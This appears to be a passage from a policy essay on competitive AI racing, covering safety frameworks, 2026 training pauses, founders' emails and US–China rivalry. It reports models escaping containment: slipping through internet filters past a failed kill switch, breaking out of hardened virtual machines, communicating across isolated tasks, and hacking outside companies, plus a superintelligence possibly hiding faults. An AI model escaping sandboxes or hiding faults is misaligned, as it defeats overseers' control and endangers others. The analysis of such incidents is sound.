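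Two countries can race even if both doubt that the winner would keep the prize. A country with these doubts will race if it is only 75% sure that its rival shares them, because it needs to be 80% sure to hold back. This gives governments an unusual reason to share intelligence. A state that discovers that the winner would not keep the prize gains little from secrecy and could gain a great deal by convincing its rival.

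Each side may also think its own AI is safer. Tan calls the resulting extra reason to deploy first the "saviour premium":

D × (own chance of alignment − rival's chance of alignment)

If a developer gives itself a 60% chance and its rival 40%, the premium is 20 when D is 100 and 200 when D is 1,000. Here the size of the catastrophe matters again, but a larger one pushes the developer to go faster. With D at 100, the premium alone exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the developer would want to deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. Both rivals can reason this way, although at most one can be right that its own chance is higher.

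Such a developer still has to consider how likely its rival is to wait. With D at 1,000 and V at 80, it should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to deploy otherwise. For two developers who considered themselves equally safe, that threshold was 94%. Confidence in one's own safety therefore makes a race much easier to start, but it doesn't make racing the right choice against a rival that would probably hold back.

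For the same reason, growing fear of AI could either bring a pause closer or speed up the race. Roussel and colleagues cite researchers' warnings, opinion polls and government summits since 2023 as signs that people now see losing control as more harmful than they did before, which in their model brings a moratorium closer. Tan expects that even a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, and that it could speed up the race if each side thought its own AI was safer. A frightened government is more likely to pause if it distrusts its own AI as much as its rival's.

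## Has competition made AI companies less careful?

In the models, rivals make each other less careful. This is hard to test on real companies, because nobody can observe how careful a company would have been without rivals. Suppose a company cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to two. It might fear a competitor's next release, it might have learned that it never found anything in the other six weeks, or it might want to start selling sooner, as a monopolist might too. Rivalry is the most likely explanation when a change closely follows a competitor's move or when the company names competitors as the reason. Even then, the company may be using its rivals as an excuse for something it wanted to do anyway.

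### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks are a good place to start, because companies publish them and sometimes explain what they changed. OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to meet four conditions:

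- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment in public;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Of these conditions, the one about overall risk gets easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first careless release creates a 10% chance of a disastrous attack. A second company's system might raise this only to 11%, because most would-be attackers already have the first one. The second company could call that a small increase, although the same system would have added ten points if it had come first. If five later companies each add a point and reason this way, the chance rises to 15%, while each company thinks it has done little harm.

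Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the new version, found that the framework was not much of a commitment in the first place, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework again (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

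Anthropic made a deeper change. It published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. The original Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. It writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version as of early December.

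Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also introduced an appendix on competitors. The table gives its commitments as they stand in version 3.4.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
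| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline in which the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold in a year. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year, because two years of ninefold growth would happen in one.

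The promise to delay while ahead follows the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a lead gives a developer room for caution. But the appendix does not cover the case that worries the modellers most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but does not promise to.

OpenAI and Anthropic also respond differently when they are unsure what their rivals are doing. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has good evidence about its rivals, which it concedes it will often lack. Since a company can rarely see how careful its competitors are, Anthropic's promises may seldom apply.

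Anthropic limits its use of rivals as a justification. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and report what it did to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. These rules would expose the reasoning of the five companies in the example, but might not stop it.

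Google DeepMind's wording is milder. Its Frontier Safety Framework has gone through four versions since May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* quotes a passage that calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good", best protected when the whole industry takes part. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports a similar statement about security measures. The quoted passage describes where the benefits come from and does not permit relaxing any safeguards, though a company could use its reasoning to do less while others lag. The latest version, from April 2026, raised one security standard.

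### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic itself attributes the change of February 2026 to a "collective action problem" among rival developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

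Competition clearly contributed, but Anthropic was preparing for a problem more than reacting to one, since it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, participants debate whether Anthropic's earlier commitments ever meant that it would pause alone. One of them quotes an older essay on such commitments, which described delaying a model until its safeguards were ready and made no exception for careless rivals. The fear was not new, because the same essay warned that responsible companies might be the only ones to comply.

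Doubts about the earlier policy also played a part. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. He was not at the company when it made them. If he is right, Anthropic might have loosened its policy even without rivals. But a company without competitors would have no reason to make its promises depend on them, so at least that part of the change comes from rivalry.

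Anthropic didn't mention rivals when it explained several earlier changes. In October 2024 it extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had made its staff test often at the expense of thoroughness. It also gave up a fixed safety margin between the models it tested and the dangerous level of capability, because it thought the science of testing was too immature for it to determine how large the margin should be. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards need not cover theft by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards.

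Anthropic says each of these changes reflects a better understanding of the risk, and its arguments are reasonable. Each change also made the policy easier to comply with, so ordinary haste could have been a motive too. In the same policy, Anthropic admits that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing the company's internal discussions, and there is no good reason to attribute these changes to competitors.

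### Testing time and safety staff

In April 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Competition may be the reason, since OpenAI had far stronger rivals by 2025. But its new framework also relied on automated tests, which take less time, and a company that releases more models has less time to test each one, with or without rivals. Developers don't routinely publish how many days or people they devote to testing a model, so it is hard to know whether shorter reviews are worse.

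There is better evidence that rivalry changes what a company's staff work on. TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* (2026) reports that Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo in December 2025 calling for improvements to ChatGPT, when critics were praising Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic was winning business customers. Criddle (2026) reported in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that ten current and former employees described a shift of resources from experimental work to the chatbot. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that the company was still committed to long-term research.

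The shift is one of the clearest effects of competition on record, because it followed directly from rivals' success. Its effect on caution is less clear. The teams reportedly left short of resources worked on video and image generation and on long-term research. A company that reassigns people this quickly might also reassign its safety researchers in the next emergency, but the reports don't show that it did so in this one.

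In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. By that August, nearly half of the staff who had worked on AGI safety had left, according to a former researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). People leave for many reasons, and some went to competitors, as John Schulman did when he moved to Anthropic that month. Their departures therefore did not always weaken safety research as a whole.

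In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, and had given its work to existing teams. OpenAI disputed this in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), where a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior people in separate areas are responsible for the work, and the dispute is over whether they still form a team.

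Several people responsible for safety or ethics left OpenAI at around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. CTech quotes a source who told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. But these departures were part of a wider turnover among senior staff. The former chief operating officer had also left, and the head of the applications business had become a consultant.

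OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public. That is an ordinary commercial motive, and no report connects the change to a particular competitor's move. OpenAI may want the money partly to keep up with its rivals, but by that standard almost any fundraising would count as racing. Whether the new arrangement weakened safety depends mostly on whether anyone in it can still stop a model.

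### Pauses and delays in 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. OpenAI describes a model at this level as able to devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company slowed Astra's development and told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

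Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The background, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was the evidence about Astra and an incident in which other OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety, and its framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level.

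OpenAI paused again later that month, for about eleven days. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and got out of its restricted training environment. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It then set its strongest models to attack its new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how they broke out of hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated.

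In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out separate precautions for three stages:

- **Research:** models train without live internet access, and a central system can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order.
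- **Use inside the company:** staff test the models' alignment and monitor their behaviour closely.
- **Release:** further safeguards protect against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. That is longer than Google held the record for the best model in spring 2025, and about an eighth of the average American lead over China. OpenAI therefore risked losing ground, although the first pause covered only some of its training and much of its other work continued.

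A revised view of the risk best explains these pauses. In both cases the company had new evidence about what its models could do, and it paused despite its interest in moving fast. A written rule also supported the August pause, which suggests that a safety framework can change what a company does even in a close race. There may have been commercial reasons to pause too, because a company preparing to sell shares might lose more from another break-in than from a two-week delay.

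The pauses are weaker evidence of how careful OpenAI had been before, because both came after a model had reached systems it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI may have rushed and left the containment weak, or it may have taken its time and been surprised by new abilities. The public accounts don't show which happened, and none of them attributes the weak containment to pressure from a rival.

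Anthropic slowed down too, though it had removed the promise of a general pause from its policy nine months earlier. On 30 November it suspended the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve future ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that this period could grow.

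The 14-day wait slows a company only a little at today's pace but could slow it a great deal in an intelligence explosion. If a company produces a new generation of models every three months and each helps to build the next, two weeks add about 15% to the cycle. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. Older models could keep working during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be somewhat smaller.

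In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls these steps voluntary and unilateral. Earlier in the year, according to Semafor, he and the head of Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. The steps show that a company can slow down without that help for at least a few weeks, but not that it could do so for a year while rivals caught up. Anthropic can also reverse the steps at any time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a more formal policy on the speed of its research.

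Competition can also reward caution. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with some customers, but concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". This is a chief executive's account of his own company. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, also credits Anthropic with bold stands and costly decisions, though he doubts that they are enough.

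Such rewards probably favour the kinds of safety that recruits and customers can see, such as a published policy. Recruits and customers can't see which version of a model a company rejected, as when Anthropic chose a more usable version of Mythos 5 over one with more alignment training. Anthropic didn't need a threat from a rival to make that choice, and a company with no competitors might also have preferred the more convenient product, although it would have had less to fear from customers who found the safer one annoying.

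### What 272 experts expect

Experts think competitive pressure could do enormous harm. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. After three rounds, "competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual.

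In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or only a financial loss of over $100 billion, so the 16.6% is not an estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI. It also can't be added to the figures for the other risks, because a race that led a company to release a dangerous system might count under several of those risks.

The study also can't show that competition has already made companies careless. Its definition of competitive dynamics includes the idea that a race makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the experts were estimating how much harm this would do. They answered before the pauses of 2026, which might have changed some minds in either direction, because OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to pause, but only after tests had gone wrong.

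The experts estimated that, with practical safety measures in place, only five of the 24 risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Competitive dynamics was not among the five, but every risk stayed above 5%, so its estimate must have fallen from 16.6% to between 5% and 10%. Across all the risks, the experts held AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for acting, and considered users and the general public most exposed. This fits Gan's explanation that companies race too fast because each counts only its own losses.

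## Why do people who expect the danger keep building?

Many of the developers whom those experts held most responsible feared AI before they started building it. In emails and essays, they explained that they went ahead mostly because of who would build it otherwise. OpenAI is the best-documented case, because its founders fell out and their private emails became evidence in court.

### A rival to Google

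On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If so, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world. The emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

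Altman's plan included precautions. Safety would be a "first-class requirement", the company would "aggressively support all regulation", and the board would have to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity. The project was meant to keep AI out of the hands of a few people. But where it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five wealthy men from the technology industry would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

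Competition shaped OpenAI from the start. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's or Facebook's spending. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to offer OpenAI's recruits far more money, and the next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

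OpenAI's founders at first hoped to prevent domination by spreading AI widely. Co-founder Greg Brockman argued in March 2016 that many agents of similar ability could keep any bad actor in check. But the founders had already agreed in private that this openness would not last. In January a correspondent had warned Musk that publishing everything could make AI more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the company's leading scientist, replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal. He added that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk answered "Yup".

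By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had realised how much computing power they would need. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes their letters from that year. In July, Sutskever listed what a company in the business of "building safe AGI" needed. He named the best results every year, 5,000 specialised chips instead of 600, more staff, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware, but not safety research.

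The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money, but disagreed about who should control it. On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, so they opposed a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He resigned as co-chair the following February and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

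OpenAI chose which of these letters to publish while Musk was suing it, and the choice favours OpenAI. Its summary quotes Musk saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but leaves out the rest of the sentence, "but this will change quickly". The full email also describes a board of up to 16 people on which Musk would have a quarter of the influence. The founders' letter is more convincing where it embarrasses them. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they hadn't objected to Musk's terms earlier because the thought of making money within two or three years had been driving their decisions.

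In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was heading for certain failure relative to Google. Brockman replied that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in a close race. In the same email he proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. He could acknowledge the danger and still propose this expansion because he believed that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Those three years ended in early 2021, and in September 2026 OpenAI had to stop training because a model had got out of its restricted environment.

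### What the court heard

Musk's case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Musk testified he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google. Both sides said they had wanted to keep AGI out of any one person's control, and each accused the other of seeking that control. With the jury out of the room, the judge remarked that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in exactly the same field.

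The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, told the court that the first company with AGI would have a large and growing lead, and that the struggle for that lead was itself a threat to humanity. In pretrial testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he recalled the head of Google DeepMind saying that they were in a race they "couldn't pull out of". This is Russell's account of a private conversation. If it is accurate, the head of DeepMind felt trapped in a race that OpenAI's founders, who had set out to stop him, had helped to create.

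Russell thought people would accept a risk of extinction from AI of about one in 100 million per year. He said many leading experts and chief executives put the risk at around 25%. Even spread evenly over a century, that would be about 0.3% a year, nearly 300,000 times that limit. Russell acknowledged that nobody can calculate the true figure, but by their own estimates these executives are taking a risk that few people would accept from an airline or a power station.

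The trial didn't settle who was telling the truth about the founders' motives. After two hours the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge dismissed the suit and Musk promised to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

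### A careful developer at the front

Altman's 2015 reasoning is still a common justification for joining the race. If powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful company that stays out only leaves others to build it. A company that takes part can study the most capable models, advise governments from experience and set standards that competitors copy. Anthropic used part of this argument when it gave up its promise to pause even if others did not.

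Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a careless developer's AI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster and a careful developer's has a 20% chance. If the careful one enters and is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

But its entry also creates a race. If the pressure adds ten percentage points to each developer's risk, the total is back to 40%. Entering therefore reduces the danger only if

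chance of finishing first × difference in risk > risk added by rivalry

The argument for starting a safer company assumes that the newcomer is safer, stays safer under pressure and doesn't speed up its rivals much. Founders are poor judges of this, because few expect their own company to be careless. OpenAI's founders wanted to counterbalance Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after leaving OpenAI. Each may have been right about the company they distrusted, but together they turned a field that Google had dominated into a contest among four companies.

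The calculation leaves out the founders' greatest fear in 2015, a single winner with nobody to restrain it. Someone who fears a DeepMind dictatorship more than an accident could still prefer four competing developers to one. But this defence works only if the competitors stay close enough to check each other, and a close race leaves them the least time for safety.

### Spending the lead later

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that racing makes caution possible, because a country that is level with its rival or behind can't slow down without losing. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that a "healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the United States could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on alignment during the intelligence explosion. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. The best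 thing about this argument is that it takes the danger seriously.

However, a lead gives the leader less time to pause than its size suggests. In the earlier example of a fourfold speed-up, the leader is 15 months ahead, measured at the old pace, three months after automating its research. If it stops there, the follower needs three months to automate its own research and three more to cover the remaining distance at the new speed. The leader can therefore pause for only six months before the follower catches up, which is the same as its lead at the start of the race. If alignment takes a year, the leader has to resume before the work is done or let its rival pass.

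The leading American company is often only weeks ahead of the next, so it can't use the country's lead over China to pause unless its domestic competitors stop too. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of the American effort, which would solve this problem but make the race more openly one between states.

Rendall and colleagues find two further assumptions in the plan. The first is that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and would then either accept an American safety regime or be weak enough for the United States to disarm it without unacceptable losses. The second is that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" but, in their view, has shown little concern for alignment. OpenAI paused twice in 2026, but only after alarming evidence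 about its own models. If a superintelligence hid its faults, the leading developer might see no reason to pause.

### Democracies first

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) adds a political reason to keep building. A dictatorship with superintelligence might never lose power, whereas democracies have courts, elections and a free press, and the governments in a coalition of democracies could restrain one another. Amodei therefore wants such a coalition to get ahead, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and offer other countries a share of the benefits. If somebody is certain to dominate, this is a good argument that it should be a coalition of democracies.

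The case for racing assumes that the AI will obey whoever builds it. It also assumes that a democracy would survive having superintelligence as a weapon, which Katzke and Futerman doubt. How much risk a country should take to get there first depends on whether defeat would be as bad as extinction. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

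In a January 2018 email, Brockman reversed the slogan. He wanted OpenAI to convey a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that it would rather lose than gamble with the world. When OpenAI published the email in December 2024, it wrote in the same post that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". The two statements are compatible, since a country can try to lead without accepting any risk to do so, but the company now emphasized winning.

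Amodei's position in 2026 combines this argument with Aschenbrenner's. In July Anthropic asked for tighter export controls to extend the American lead. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. The export controls and the slowdown are compatible if the controls give American companies time that they then use for safety. But the companies would all have to agree to use it that way, and the controls might convince China that it is in a race for domination.

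### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance, argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a paper that Rendall and colleagues quote. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. It adds that many people who promote the story about China also profit from it, through their investments or through lighter regulation.

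OpenAI's letters support part of this. In 2015, its founders feared a rival in California. China became a reason for action in July 2017, when Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's plans for AI and suggested that they might be another reason to "change course". Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit company, followed at some point by a government project.

The rivalry with China came up at a Senate hearing in May 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz, who said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, who also wanted to win. Altman, who had promised ten years earlier to support all regulation, asked at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Companies benefit from the story of a race with China, but that doesn't make it false. Musk probably meant his 2017 remark, because he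 made it in private.

The evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is mixed. The Chinese plan in Musk's article was to match American research by 2020 and lead the world by 2030, to help farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance. This is an ambitious industrial policy, but not a plan to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, or any public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Moonshot's decision to publish the weights of its best model also looks unlike a bid for monopoly, although giving a model away can be good business for a company that is behind. Washington has acted inconsistently too. It let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government convinced it was racing for world domination would be unlikely to do.

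There is also evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Any government would also want to hide a superintelligence programme, so public silence is weak evidence that China doesn't have one.

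Ó hÉigeartaigh seems mostly right about where the story came from. China is competing hard in AI, but no public evidence shows that it is racing for domination. The story could still come true if Trump's promises to win persuade China's leaders that they have to race.

### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking such a race, because at most one side can win, so the United States might lose, and because the race might cause a war. The race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear state that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win, and one might not know that hackers had already crippled its forces.

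The third danger is that both sides lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With so many projects, the least cautious can decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

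1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

For someone confident of winning and of avoiding war, only this last danger is a reason not to race. The warning that America might lose could encourage it to race harder. A supporter of racing could also cite the survey, because an agreement between two governments wouldn't stop all 72 projects. But few of those projects could afford the computing power that frontier models need in 2026, so an agreement between the two leading countries would still cover most of the near-term danger.

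### A ladder in the dark

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI explain why nobody stops by comparing AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays much more than the last, but one rung, and nobody knows which, kills everyone, including people who never climbed. A company that stops gives up the money and is no safer if the others keep going.

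Success can also mislead the climbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of the next ten rungs is deadly, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. The first step then carries a 5% risk. After nine safe steps, the chance that there is a deadly rung has fallen to about 9%, so the climbers have good reason to feel reassured. But if there is one, it must be the tenth, so the last step, which also brings the largest reward, is nearly twice as dangerous as the first.

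Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, list what happened in the year after the original book came out. Coding agents took over tasks that had occupied programmers for hours. By March, Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a nation state. In May, agents inside OpenAI began to escape their restrictions, and by July they were breaking into other companies. Each of these advances made the technology more valuable as well as more dangerous, and the companies kept building more capable systems.

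Those incidents are also the best reason to doubt the ladder picture, in which climbers get no warning. Real developers have seen their models misbehave and have sometimes paused in response. A dangerous system might also do limited damage first and frighten governments into acting. Critics who expect alignment to succeed don't think there is a deadly rung at all. But a developer who believes in the deadly rung can still keep climbing if it thinks the rung is further up.

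## What would make caution pay?

Some proposals to make developers stop building more capable AI, or at least build it more carefully, would reduce the reward for being first. Others would keep developers from gaining time by skipping safety work, charge them for the danger they create, or give each of them better reason to believe that the others will hold back.

### Sharing the prize

A developer has less reason to fear losing if the winner shares its gains. In RAND's game, being first was worth 100 points and being second was worth 20, and both countries raced. If the winner had to give the loser slightly more than 15 points, neither country would gain by accelerating alone. Sharing also lowers enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the earlier example, where the leader was ahead by 0.2, it could be completely safe if enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.2.

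Nobody could force a winner that dominated the world to keep a promise to share. If rivals think the promise is only 50% likely to hold, it has to be about twice as generous to have the same effect as one they fully trust. A joint project partly avoids this problem by giving every member a stake before anyone has won. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would do the most advanced AI research on behalf of its member states, which would ban such research everywhere else. But governments would have to share their best ideas with rivals, and a member could copy the results and leave. Whoever gained control of the consortium would also control the only superintelligence.

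OpenAI's 2018 Charter made competitors a similar offer. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would end a close race when the developers most needed time for safety work.

The promise appears to be formally in force, although OpenAI's chief executive no longer lists it among the company's principles. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also required the company to adopt the Charter when it restructured in October 2025, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote only that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI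 efforts" before it goes further, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the promise and explain how it would carry it out.

OpenAI could easily avoid keeping its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, and its founders started the company because they distrusted the leading developer at the time. The promise also works best when one project is clearly ahead. If two companies each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, each can argue that the other should stop.

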